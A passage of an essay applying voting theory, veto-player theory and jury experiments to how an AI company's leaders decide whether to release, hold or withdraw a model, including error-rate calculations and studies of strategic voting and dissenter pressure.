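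Nobody knows R. Suppose a needless delay costs $100 million and a disaster would cost $200 billion. If one wrong release in a hundred led to disaster, the average wrong release would cost $2 billion, R would be 20, and a majority vote would be best. If one in ten did, R would be 200 and the company should require four votes. A company that counts only its own losses will also estimate a lower R than the public would.

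The best rule also depends on the proportion of models that are unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, every boundary is 11 times as high, and a majority remains best up to R = 396. In a 1984 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. They were comparing economic systems, and their conclusion wouldn't carry over to a decision where one bad project could cause a catastrophe.

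Better reviewers reduce the need for a supermajority. If each were right 95% of the time, a three-to-two vote for release would give odds of 171 to 1, so a majority would be enough at R = 100. Larger groups also reduce the need for a supermajority, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many more members vote for release than against. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, R = 100 requires a lead of three votes, such as four of five, six of nine or nine of fifteen. A company that adds members but keeps the same fixed share may therefore make its rule stricter than it intended.

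### What an executive gains from advisers

The comparison so far assumes that the executive ignores everyone else, which is unfair to the single-executive rule. Nitzan and Paroush describe one decision-maker consulting a panel of experts. A chief executive who asked all five reviewers and released only when enough of them approved would make the same errors as a committee with the same approval threshold. The single-executive rule is dangerous because nothing forces the executive to do this.

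An executive can in theory do better than a simple vote by giving more weight to better judges. Nitzan and Paroush show that each person's weight should be the logarithm of the odds that they are right. If the head of safety testing is right 95% of the time, their opinion should count slightly more than twice as much as that of a colleague who is right 80% of the time.

The same formula shows when an executive should overrule everybody else. Suppose a release and a hold look equally good before anyone gives an opinion. If four colleagues are each right 80% of the time, the executive should overrule all four only if he or she is right more than 99.6% of the time. If the colleagues are each right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 84%. These thresholds are hard to apply because a company makes too few such decisions a year for most executives to have a measurable record. An overconfident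 executive could also use the same argument to ignore everyone.

### Consent depends on testing objections

Consent works like unanimity, except that some doubts disappear because the reviewer never raises them or because the group answers them.

First suppose that half of all doubts stand, whether or not they are sound. Consent then favours reviewers who are stubborn or good at arguing. Each reviewer doubts 80% of unsafe models and so blocks 40% of them. The chance that none of the five blocks an unsafe model is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Each reviewer also doubts 20% of safe models and blocks 10%, so at least one reviewer blocks a safe model 41% of the time. The company would do better with a majority vote, which makes each error 5.8% of the time.

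Suppose the group is good at testing objections, so that 80% of sound doubts stand but only 20% of mistaken ones do. Each reviewer then blocks 64% of unsafe models and 4% of safe ones. Wrong releases fall to 0.6% and wrong holds to 18%, both lower than under the four-of-five rule, and the total loss at R = 100 falls from 30 to 23.

The improvement comes from the testing. If the company repeats the pathogen trial to answer an objection, it learns something new about the model, and a committee that repeated the trial before voting would also make fewer mistakes. Consent makes such testing more likely because the release can't go ahead until somebody has dealt with the objection, whereas under majority rule the supporters can outvote the objector.

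A group can also easily test objections badly. It must uphold about three-quarters of sound doubts to keep wrong releases below 1%, and that may be difficult if it demands strong evidence for every objection. It would have to resolve about 94% of mistaken doubts to hold back as few safe models as majority rule does. Consent therefore works better for questions that a further test can settle than for vague but possibly justified fears.

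### Five votes based on one report

These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently and vote for what they believe, though some rules give people a reason to vote against their own judgement. Independence is especially doubtful inside a company, where the five may have read the same test report, used the same methods and worked with the same people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but they can still all be misled by the same evidence.

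Suppose all five voters rely on one shared test report half the time, and otherwise judge independently as before. The report is right 80% of the time. Unanimity now releases 10% of unsafe models, up from 0.03%, because the voters use the report half the time and it is wrong 20% of the time. A majority releases 13% of unsafe models and holds 13% of safe ones. Unanimity therefore prevents only slightly more wrong releases than a majority, yet it still holds 44% of safe models.

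Adding reviewers who use the same report can't bring wrong releases below 10% under either rule. Similarly, in Dietrich and Spiekermann's (2012) revised jury theorem, large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible, because shared evidence can mislead everyone.

A unanimous vote is then much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Five votes for release give odds of only about 51 to 1, compared with 9,216 to 1 when the reviewers were independent. A four-to-one vote is stronger evidence, still giving 576 to 1, because the disagreement shows that the reviewers weren't all just following the report. That ranking depends on the artificial assumption that either all of them follow it or none do. Even so, a company should be cautious about a quick unanimous vote by people who have all read the same summary.

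An influential colleague can have a similar effect. If the chief executive speaks first and each of the other four copies that opinion half the time, a majority errs 17% of the time, almost as often as the executive would alone. If release required a unanimous vote, the company would release 2.6% of unsafe models, about 80 times as many as if all five voted independently.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion makes people's judgements more alike but usually also makes each person better informed. A company could keep some independence between judgements and still gain from discussion by having reviewers write down their judgements before they meet, or by paying for a second set of tests from a different team. The separate risk estimates in OpenAI's dissent reports could help for the same reason, and may do more than another veto held by someone who has read only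 the original safety case.

### A field test with mutual funds

This theory is hard to test on real organisations because they rarely keep track of the good projects they turned down. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) avoids this problem by studying mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Funds have to publish their holdings, so a researcher can see which shares they bought, which they passed over, and how both performed afterward.

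Csaszar examined 153,457 purchases by 609 American funds between late 2004 and early 2007, using descriptions by analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, to identify how each fund made decisions. One manager decided in 324 funds. Csaszar classified another 233 as requiring the managers to agree unanimously and 52 as letting each manager buy shares independently. Buying a share that then did worse than the average for the fund's usual range of investments was an error of commission, similar to a wrong release. Passing over one that did better was an error of omission, similar to a wrong hold. To compare funds fairly, Csaszar measured each fund's errors against those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares.

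The results fit Sah and Stiglitz's predictions. Funds where any manager could buy made 30% to 50% more purchases than funds that required agreement. They made fewer errors of omission, by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, and more errors of commission, by 0.15 to 0.18. Csaszar estimates that reducing an error by 0.15 standard deviations would raise an annual return of 10% to about 11.3%. Funds with one manager were in between on both errors but did not differ significantly from funds that required agreement.

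The two kinds of error cost a fund about the same, and their combined total was no lower under any of the three structures than it would have been with random picks. The study therefore supports the trade-off but not the idea that committees make better decisions overall, perhaps because share prices are so hard to predict. In another study, Patel, Sarkissian and Xia found that fund teams with more equal decision-making had higher returns and more skill at choosing investments, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*. But they compared equal teams with hierarchical ones, not teams that require different numbers of approvals for a purchase.

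Csaszar's evidence also has important limitations. When Morningstar's description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they all had to agree. Csaszar also dropped the fewer than 1% of funds that required more than one approval but not all, and so couldn't test majority rule or a four-of-five rule. The funds chose their own structures, so other differences between them might explain part of the result. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either error.

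Csaszar also found the pattern only when funds bought shares, with no significant effect on errors in selling. In interviews, fund managers said they deliberate over purchases but often sell semi-automatically, when the price falls or for tax reasons.

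## Veto-player theory: why vetoes protect what is already happening

Voting theory treats the reviewers as people who share a goal but sometimes misjudge the facts. A company's leaders may also want different things, and when they meet, a model is often already in use or being trained. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory for this kind of decision in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and the book *Veto Players* (2002).

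A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The House, the Senate and the president are veto players over American federal law, and so is each party in a coalition government. In Tsebelis's theory, the status quo can be replaced only by an alternative that every veto player prefers to it. Political scientists call the set of these alternatives the winset. If the winset is empty, the status quo stays in place even if some of the players dislike it.

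Adding a veto player can shrink the winset, the set of changes that every veto player would accept, or leave it as it was. It can never enlarge the winset, because any change that satisfies four people also satisfies any three of them. The winset also shrinks as the players' wishes move further apart. Having many veto players who disagree therefore produces stability, which is good or bad depending on what it preserves. Italy and Switzerland both have many veto players, and Tsebelis expects Italy's deficits to stay high and Switzerland's to stay low.

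### The power to propose

In a simple example, three leaders are deciding how widely to release a new model, on a scale from 0 (kept internal) to 10 (fully open). The chief executive's ideal is 9, the head of product's is 7 and the head of safety's is 4. Each prefers options closer to their own ideal, and all three must agree to any change. The model is now at 0.

The safety head prefers any level between 0 and 8 to keeping the model internal, since 0 and 8 are equally far from 4. The other two would accept any level above 0, so the winset runs from just above 0 to just below 8.

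The level of access within that range depends on who makes the proposal. If the chief executive can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the offer will be almost 8, and the safety head will accept because that is still slightly better than 0. If the safety head makes the offer, access will be 4. The safety head's veto keeps the chief executive from getting 9, which would be possible under majority rule with the product head's vote, but access is still almost four points higher when the chief executive makes the offer than when the safety head does.

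*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses this reasoning to argue that Congress has more influence over American legislation than the president, because Congress writes the bill and the president can usually only accept or veto it. A safety team that reviews launch plans that others wrote is in the president's position. It might gain more from drafting the access plan than from a second veto.

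A level of almost 8 would be only a tiny improvement for the safety head, and Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, doubts that people always accept such offers. Ganghof suggests measuring their willingness with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from their ideal that they will accept, divided by the distance between their ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. If the safety head's ratio is 0.6, the furthest acceptable level is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points from 4, so the chief executive can get no more than 6.4. A reputation for turning down poor offers therefore makes a veto stronger.

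### When a veto adds nothing

Removing the product head's veto would change none of these results, and the winset would still run from 0 to 8. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". In 1995 the absorption rule covered only players with identical positions, but Tsebelis later extended it to any player whose preferences lie between those of the others.

On a single scale, a person prefers a proposal to the status quo if their ideal is on the proposal's side of the halfway point between the two. If the ideals of 4 and 9 are both on that side, so is every ideal between them, including 7. The product head therefore never objects to a change that the other two both want. The power to propose would still be valuable to the product head, who could use it to get exactly 7.

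Adding vetoes can therefore make a process look stricter without changing any outcome. If OpenAI's research and safety leaders differ only in how cautious they are about a training run, a veto for anyone between the most and least cautious veto holders has no effect. That veto may matter if the leaders also disagree about a second question, such as how closely to monitor the run, because someone in the middle on caution can be at an extreme on monitoring.

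### A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss

The rule also applies to appointments. Tsebelis argues that when governing parties choose the judges of a constitutional court, they pick people whose policy positions they know, so the court is usually absorbed. A chief executive can choose a safety officer in the same way. If the new officer's ideal is 8 instead of 4, it lies between the product head's and the chief executive's ideals. All three still have vetoes, but the chief executive can now get 9, the same result as when deciding alone.

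Ganghof replies that people who share a goal may still disagree about policy. German politicians and judges both believe in taxing different kinds of income equally. But politicians nearly always want exceptions because they also have to think about budgets and elections, while the Constitutional Court has to consider what is legally defensible. The court became an important veto player over taxes. Similarly, a chief executive might appoint an officer who shares the company's aims but, after reading the test results, wants to allow much less access than the chief executive expected.

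The chief executive could then dismiss the officer. If the officer insists on 4, access is five points below the chief executive's ideal. Dismissal is worthwhile if a more agreeable replacement is available and the drawbacks for the chief executive, which might include bad publicity, resignations and a delayed launch, amount to less than those five points. An officer who expects to be replaced may give way first. With a sacrifice ratio of 1.25, an officer whose ideal is 4 would accept 9, even though on policy grounds alone the officer would prefer to keep the model internal. Ganghof suggests that small coalition parties sometimes accept policy losses in the same way to stay in government.

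Tsebelis treats the power to appoint or dismiss a government as irrelevant when classifying presidents, but inside a company the power to appoint or dismiss people can determine whether a veto is real. The veto may also not last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, studied 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015 to learn when veto institutions can have influence without coming under pressure for reform. A company can abolish a post far more easily than a country can abolish an upper house, so a safety officer who often says no needs protection both from dismissal and from abolition of the post.

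### Retreating from a release

Now suppose the model has been released at an access level of 7.9 and signs of danger appear. If nobody's ideal level changes, the chief executive will accept only more access and the safety head only less, so access stays at 7.9. The chief executive's veto now blocks every cut, though it had no effect before the release because the chief executive preferred every possible level to 0.

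Any level between 4 and 9 would be stuck in the same way. If the safety head had written the original plan, the model would have been released at level 4. If the danger signs then lowered the safety head's ideal to 1, the other two would still refuse to reduce access. But under majority rule, the safety and product heads could cut access from 7.9 to just above 6.1. Below 6.1, the product head would rather keep access at 7.9.

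The assumption that danger signs wouldn't change the chief executive's mind may be unrealistic. Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes people want from the policies they support to get them. The chief executive presumably wants revenue without a disaster, and prefers 9 because it seems safe enough. Evidence that 9 isn't safe can lead the chief executive to prefer a lower number without changing the underlying goal.

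Ganghof's example is the American tax reform of 1986, which put pressure on other countries to cut their own rates. Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with more veto players made smaller cuts. Yet the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made large ones, although they didn't generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Ganghof concludes that finance ministers had changed their beliefs about what high rates would do. If the American reform also persuaded the other veto players in each country, their number should hardly have mattered. Ganghof's research supports this, since Australia's Senate could have vetoed the cuts but didn't.

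New evidence can make it possible to scale back a release in the same way, but only if it persuades the people whose vetoes block the change. If the chief executive's ideal falls below 7.9, some reduction becomes possible. If it falls to 6 and the others don't change, the product head becomes the obstacle, with the highest ideal at 7. Complete withdrawal requires all three to prefer 0 to 7.9, so every ideal must be below 3.95, which for the chief executive means a drop of more than five points.

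The people with the most to lose from a withdrawal may also be the hardest to persuade. Ganghof cites psychological research showing that people search for and judge evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they already want. A chief executive who has just announced the launch has an obvious reason to want the evidence to support it. Before the release, the company could ask all three leaders to write down which findings would make them support a withdrawal, but it would still need a rule for cases where one of them later reinterprets the findings.

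### Separate rules for releasing and stopping

A company should therefore count its veto players separately for releases and for stops. To be cautious in both decisions, it needs many vetoes over release and few over stopping.

Countries also use different rules for different decisions. Constitutional changes often require supermajorities, while central banks, which may have to move quickly, set interest rates by simple majority. Tsebelis also gives the example of the European Community, which changed its rule for passing legislation. Until the 1980s, each government could in practice veto legislation. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, and members then passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. Governments had also become keener on a single market, so the new rule may be only part of the explanation.

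If a company let approvals expire, access would return to 0 when its leaders failed to agree, instead of staying at 7.9. Suppose the danger signs lower only the safety head's ideal, from 4 to 2. The safety head now prefers 0 to anything above 4, so the chief executive has to offer less than 4 to keep the model available. The change in the safety head's ideal cuts access roughly in half, whereas without the expiry access would have stayed at 7.9.

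| Situation (all three must agree) | Levels all three prefer to the default | Chief executive proposes | Safety head proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 0; ideals 9, 7 and 4 | 0 to 8 | Almost 8 | 4 |
| Model at 7.9; same ideals | None | Stays at 7.9 | Stays at 7.9 |
| Model at 7.9; chief executive's ideal falls to 6 | 6.1 to 7.9 | Just above 6.1 | Just above 6.1 |
| Model at 7.9; every ideal falls by 3 | 4.1 to 7.9 | 6 | Just above 4.1 |
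| Approval expires, so the default is 0; safety head's ideal falls to 2 | 0 to 4 | Almost 4 | 2 |

Letting the safety head pause access at any time would have a similar effect without waiting for the expiry date. Both arrangements make the company more likely to withhold a model it should release. If restarting a paused model requires unanimity, the veto protects the pause, and the most worried person can keep the model off indefinitely. A company could reduce this risk by letting one person stop a model for a few days and requiring a majority to extend the pause.

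A majority rule for stopping also has to work when people are absent. The European Parliament sometimes needs the votes of more than half of all its members, including those who are absent. Tsebelis calculates that a proposal then needs three-quarters of those present if a third of the members are away, and all of those present if half are away. An emergency meeting about a model could easily take place at night or on a holiday. Unless the rule counts only those present, stopping might then require a unanimous vote.

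An easier stop rule could also make releases easier to approve. A safety head who knows that the company can never reduce access has good reason to refuse 7.9, even if it currently looks better than 0. If the company could reverse the decision, the safety head would risk less by agreeing. But no stop rule helps once a company has published the model's weights.

### Tests and objections

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory by counting significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Tsebelis expected fewer from coalitions whose parties were further apart, and more from governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The results supported these predictions.

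The effect was small, though. According to Ganghof, the most ideologically divided government passed about one fewer labour law on average than a single-party government. The result also depended on four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them had stayed in office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws. Without these four, the relationship between ideological distance and lawmaking was no longer statistically significant.

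Tsebelis also found that countries with more veto players passed more laws overall but fewer significant ones. If the same is true of companies, one with many veto players might keep adding minor safeguards to a released model but never agree to withdraw it.

Ganghof mainly objects that researchers can't observe what veto players want. Tsebelis relied on experts' ratings of each party on a general left–right scale, but a party's rating may not match its views on working hours. If the test had failed, researchers could have blamed the ratings instead of the theory. Ganghof therefore doubts that the test could count for or against veto-player theory, and sees the theory more as a coherent framework than as a testable one.

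Researchers also have to decide who counts as a veto player. David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many important laws under divided government as under unified government, which seemed to contradict the theory. Tsebelis replied that 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills by filibuster, so a major law usually needs support from both parties even when one controls the presidency and both chambers. This explanation is reasonable, but Ganghof warns that such explanations can be too easy to find. After Britain's supposedly unified government made concessions on pensions, one researcher preserved the veto-player account by counting the government as several players.

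Players with the same formal power may use it differently. An opposition party may block a law to make the government look ineffective, while a small party with no hope of governing may be more accommodating. *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010), a study of Irish legislation from 1949 to 2000, found that the country's party politics conflicted with some of the theory's basic assumptions.

Tsebelis accepts that institutions alone don't determine results, and claims only to predict how much change is possible on average across many issues. This answers some of the objections, but a company facing one urgent decision can't rely on an average. The access example avoids the measurement problem by assigning numbers to everyone's preferences in advance. Its conclusions follow from those numbers, but real leaders may not know their preferences so precisely, and they may bluff about them.

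### From parliaments to companies

Tsebelis leaves out deals in which a player gives way on one issue in return for a favour on another, because allowing them would make almost any outcome possible. This assumption fits companies less well, since their leaders can easily make such deals. A chief executive might offer the safety team more computing power in exchange for a wider release, or agree to withdraw a model in exchange for quicker approval of the next one. These deals can break a deadlock, but they can also lead a player to drop a sound objection.

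A law stays much the same when a parliament fails to change it, but a model in training may become more capable each week, and users may find new ways to misuse a released one. Access can remain at 7.9 while the danger grows, so the status quo the leaders are protecting may no longer be the one they approved.

When leaders deadlock, the decision may pass to others. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to act more independently when legislators can't agree, because the legislators can't easily overrule them. In the United States, the Supreme Court ordered school desegregation when Congress had not. If a company's leaders deadlock, the engineers who run the servers may decide whether a model stays on.

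## Experiments on voting rules and discussion

The error rates calculated for the five reviewers assumed that each votes honestly, but a unanimity rule can give even a careful reviewer a reason not to. A vote matters only when it is pivotal, that is, when changing it would change the result. If a release needs all five votes, one reviewer's vote is pivotal only when the other four vote yes. A reviewer with a private doubt can therefore reason as if the other four were satisfied, because if any of them votes no, the company will hold the model anyway.

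With the earlier figures (90% of models safe, each reviewer right 80% of the time), four approvals and one doubt give odds of 576 to 1 that the model is safe. The doubting reviewer should then vote yes, even if they consider a wrong release 100 times as bad as a wrong hold. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that people who want the same outcome may rationally vote against their own evidence for this kind of reason.

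But the four colleagues may be reasoning in the same way. If they vote yes whatever they think, the doubter learns nothing from their votes and has only the starting odds of 9 to 1, which the doubt cuts to 2.25 to 1. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analyzed this reasoning for juries that must be unanimous to convict. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a wrong release, and acquitting a guilty one to a wrong hold. In equilibrium, where no juror could do better by voting differently, jurors with doubts sometimes vote to convict, just often enough that both votes look equally good to them.

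For the five reviewers, let s be the probability that a doubter votes yes, and let R again be the cost of a wrong release relative to a wrong hold. The equilibrium is the value of s that solves:

2.25 × ((0.8 + 0.2s) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = R

The left side is the doubter's odds that the model is safe, given four yes votes from people who also sometimes hide their doubts. If R is 10, doubters vote yes 53% of the time, with these results:

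| Rule, with R = 10 | Wrong releases (share of unsafe models) | Wrong holds (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 9.5% | 39% |
| Majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Unanimity now does worse than a majority on both kinds of error. Adding reviewers doesn't help, since with ten the company would release 11.6% of unsafe models. The problem is much smaller when everyone greatly fears a wrong release. At R = 100, doubters vote yes only 15% of the time and the company releases 0.3% of unsafe models, which is ten times the rate under honest voting but far below the rate under majority rule.

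### Talking before the vote

Real committees usually talk before voting. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), Coughlan showed that even a preliminary show of hands can remove the problem. At R = 10, the reviewers would all want to release a model that at least three of them consider safe. They can raise their hands honestly, then all vote yes if at least three hands went up. The formal rule is still unanimity, but the company makes each type of error only 5.8% of the time, as it would under majority rule.

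Coughlan also studied mistrials. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's basic model counts a hung jury as an acquittal, but a real hung jury can lead to a new trial. A company could likewise release a model if all five reviewers approve, reject it if all five object, and otherwise start again with new reviewers and new tests. With honest and independent votes, the chance of each kind of error would fall to about 0.1%. But the company would need three panels on average, and it might struggle to find fifteen people whose judgements are independent.

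The show of hands works because everyone wants the same thing. Suppose instead that the head of product has R = 10 and the head of safety testing has R = 100, so the first would release with three approvals and the second would need four. The head of product privately has a doubt, and three of the other four reviewers approve. If the head of product admits the doubt, the head of safety testing counts three approvals and blocks the release. If the head of product hides it, the count is four and the release goes ahead, which the head of product wants despite the doubt.

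Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved a general version of this in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). Under unanimity, members will share everything they know only if they all know that, given the same information, they would always agree on what to do. Other rules can sometimes lead members to share everything even when they are unsure of one another's preferences. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), a profile of the research, Feddersen doubts that unanimity promotes discussion as well as some people had thought.

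The conclusion can reverse if members can prove what they say. A reluctant reviewer with a veto can refuse to vote yes until colleagues produce their evidence, and can treat a missing test log as a bad sign. Much of the evidence in an AI company is in records that colleagues can check. The head of product's private feeling that the pathogen trial was badly designed is harder to check, so it is easier to withhold.

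### Coloured balls and private clues

To test the theory, experimenters need a case where they know the right answer. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had two jars of coloured balls stand for guilt and innocence. Each member of a group of three or six privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen jar, a clue that was right 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to "convict".

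Many people voted strategically. Under unanimity and without communication, members whose clue pointed to innocence still voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%. People therefore responded to the rule in roughly the direction the theory predicted, though those in the larger groups responded less than perfectly rational voters would.

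That shortfall makes a big difference to the group's decisions. If six people followed the theory exactly, they would convict 19% of innocent defendants under unanimity, compared with 7% under majority rule. At the observed rate of 48%, they would convict 6.5% under unanimity, slightly less than under majority rule. A few people also vote to acquit by mistake, and under unanimity a single such vote prevents a conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries did, contrary to the prediction. But at the 48% rate, a group of six under unanimity would also acquit about 64% of guilty defendants, compared with 26% under majority rule.

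Results from other experiments differ on how well people follow the pivotal argument. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (2015), Li and Suzuki found strategic voting even when subjects weren't told how accurate their clues were, which is closer to a real committee's position. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (2022) compared simultaneous and sequential votes, using larger juries and a stricter standard of doubt than earlier work. Subjects learned from the earlier votes they saw, but when everyone voted at once they did not reliably work out what being pivotal would imply.

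The argument is much easier to follow when reviewers vote aloud in turn, because the last reviewer has heard the other four vote yes and doesn't have to imagine it. If each of those votes reflected the reviewer's own judgment, the last reviewer has good reason to defer, but the second and third reviewers may already have been deferring to the first.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups of nine people decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Each member had a clue that was right 70% of the time. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different results, much as the theory predicted. When members could exchange messages freely before voting, those differences shrank and the groups made better decisions under every rule.

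Nine such clues put together point to the right jar about 90% of the time. If nine people instead vote honestly without talking, and a conviction needs all nine votes, they convict only 4% of the guilty. Members mostly announced their clues to the whole group, even in treatments where some of them were paid to favour one answer. They were more honest than Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument would suggest. An earlier theoretical paper, *Deliberative Voting*, had shown that free discussion can make different non-unanimous rules equivalent to each other, but not to unanimity.

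Unanimity may encourage honesty. Under majority rule, one vote rarely decides the outcome, so a member with a private reason to favour one side can act on it and leave the responsibility to others. In a laboratory experiment on such groups, members told the truth more often and paid more attention to one another's messages when the decision had to be unanimous.

### How the rule changes the discussion

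A private clue takes one sentence to report. A murder trial, like a long safety report, gives people much more to argue about. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington recruited 69 mock juries of twelve from the jury pools of three Massachusetts courts. All of them watched the same filmed re-enactment of a trial over a stabbing outside a bar. They could choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and acquittal. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, gives the results for 23 juries under each rule:

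| Votes needed | Average deliberation | Average number of holdouts at the verdict | First-degree verdicts | Hung juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 138 minutes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes | 1.6 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |

Juries that needed only eight votes finished in little more than half the time, although about nine jurors agreed on average. Juries that could outvote a minority tended to vote earlier, their large factions grew faster, and members of small factions were less likely to speak. These juries were also slightly more likely to organise the discussion around competing verdicts instead of going through the evidence together first.

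Hastie and colleagues considered first-degree murder clearly too harsh a verdict, so it looked like evidence for unanimity that no unanimous jury chose it. Saltzburg argues instead that a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four possible verdicts. By chance, the juries that needed ten votes also started with more members who favoured first-degree murder. Among juries that started with four to six such members, four of the ten that needed ten votes returned that verdict, and none of the five that needed unanimity did. If the rule made no difference, all four first-degree verdicts would still fall among those ten juries about 15% of the time. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence about discussion than about accuracy.

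Saltzburg also points out that most of the mock jurors had probably served before and knew that real juries had to be unanimous. When the experimenters asked for only eight or ten votes, the jurors may have assumed they were supposed to stop once they reached that number. Nobody told them to hear the minority out first, and Saltzburg suggests instructing juries to do so. The ten-vote juries were the most confident in their verdicts, and even their dissenters were more confident than members of unanimous juries. A leadership team's confidence after a vote is therefore weak evidence that it heard the objections properly.

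Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, measured how long each person spoke, to the second. They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, so an equal share of the talking would be 20% each, and varied the number of women and the voting rule. The groups spent about 25 minutes on average discussing how to divide money their members would later earn, then voted by secret ballot.

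A lone woman spoke for 13% of the time under majority rule and 18% under unanimity. Under unanimity, the gap between her and the men was no longer statistically significant. Members also named the person who had influenced the group most, and no lone woman in a majority-rule group came first. In groups with one or two women, a woman came first 13% of the time under majority rule and 25% under unanimity.

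Unanimity also helped outnumbered men. A lone man among four women spoke for 29% of the time under unanimity but only 18% under majority rule. Unanimity therefore gave a lone man far more than an equal share of 20%, while it brought a lone woman close to one. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found a similar pattern in interruptions in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*. When women were few and the majority decided, they received more hostile than supportive interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, supportive interruptions were more common than hostile ones.

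Each combination of rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups, so the percentages are uncertain. All the participants were white, non-Hispanic and strangers to one another. Being the only woman in a group also differs from being the only person who doubts a launch, although the head of safety testing could be both. In the mock juries, which are a closer match for a minority of opinion, people also spoke up less when the others could decide without their votes.

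*Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, by Diamond, Rose and Murphy, found something similar in recordings of real civil juries' deliberations and used them to question the move away from unanimous verdicts. Evidence from real cases matters because participants in most jury research know that nobody will go to prison or pay damages as a result of their decision.

### The pressure on the last objector

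A dissenter who speaks may still give in. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analysed answers from nearly 3,500 jurors who had decided real felony cases. More than a third said they would have given a different verdict from their jury's if it had been entirely up to them, yet only about 6% of criminal juries hang. Some may have changed their minds after the trial, but many apparently went along with a decision they did not support.

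That result gives reason to doubt that a unanimous vote amounts to five independent approvals. Some jurors may have deferred because they thought the others knew better, as they should under the pivotal argument. Others may have gone along because they wanted to go home. Both kinds of vote look the same, but only the first can carry information.

Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal Voting*, found that people also give in because they don't want to be the one who stops a group from reaching a decision. They studied trials in Louisiana, where juries could then convict without being unanimous, and found an abrupt jump in votes at the threshold between indecision and conviction. In their experiments, people whose vote could tip a group into punishing someone were more likely to vote for punishment than people whose vote could not, even when both had the same information about what others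 thought. The people with pivotal votes also came to see the target as deserving harsher treatment. Observers held a person who blocked the group's decision more responsible for the outcome than one who went along with it.

Lowering the threshold to four votes out of five would only shift this pressure to whoever could supply the fourth vote. The pressure might ease if the group treated "hold and repeat the test" as a decision in its own right, because the head of safety testing would then be supporting one of two options rather than appearing to block the only one.

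### From students and jurors to executives

The laboratory results on honest discussion are the hardest to apply to an AI company. Most of the coloured-ball groups shared a goal, and even members with different goals had only a small payment at stake. Executives often own company shares whose value a launch can affect, so several reviewers may want the release for reasons unrelated to safety and be more tempted to hide doubts. Executives also judge from overlapping reports rather than independent clues, and unlike the participants, they aren't shown the correct answer afterward.

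Expertise could make a company's decision-makers perform better or worse than the students in these experiments. They know more about the evidence than the students knew about the jar, and they can ask for the underlying data. But people who have worked together for years also know who is likely to object, and can settle the matter privately before the meeting. People skilled at strategy may also follow the pivotal argument more closely than the students did, which would bring the results of a unanimity rule closer to the poor ones Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

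The findings about pressure probably apply more strongly in an AI company than in a jury. Jurors who hold out may never see the others again, but an executive who blocks a launch has to work with the same people the next day and may fear retaliation. With nine days left before the launch, everyone can also see how much time discussion takes up. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) found that groups tended to choose less restrictive voting rules when reaching a decision was expensive and a bad decision would cost outvoted members little. Groups also earned higher profits under less restrictive rules. In an AI company, though, a group's profits would not reflect the harm to outsiders.

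The voting rule probably affects discussion inside a company in the same direction as in the experiments, though the size of the effect may differ. Longer deliberation under stricter rules follows almost directly from having to persuade more people, and a majority has less reason to listen to someone whose vote it doesn't need. But none of the mock juries or five-person groups included a boss who could promote or dismiss the others. If the chief executive has already backed the launch, the head of safety testing may not speak as freely as a stranger in a laboratory, even with a veto. A company could check whether reviewers are holding back by privately asking all five, after the vote, what they would have done if the decision had been theirs alone.

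## Quaker meetings: deciding without a vote

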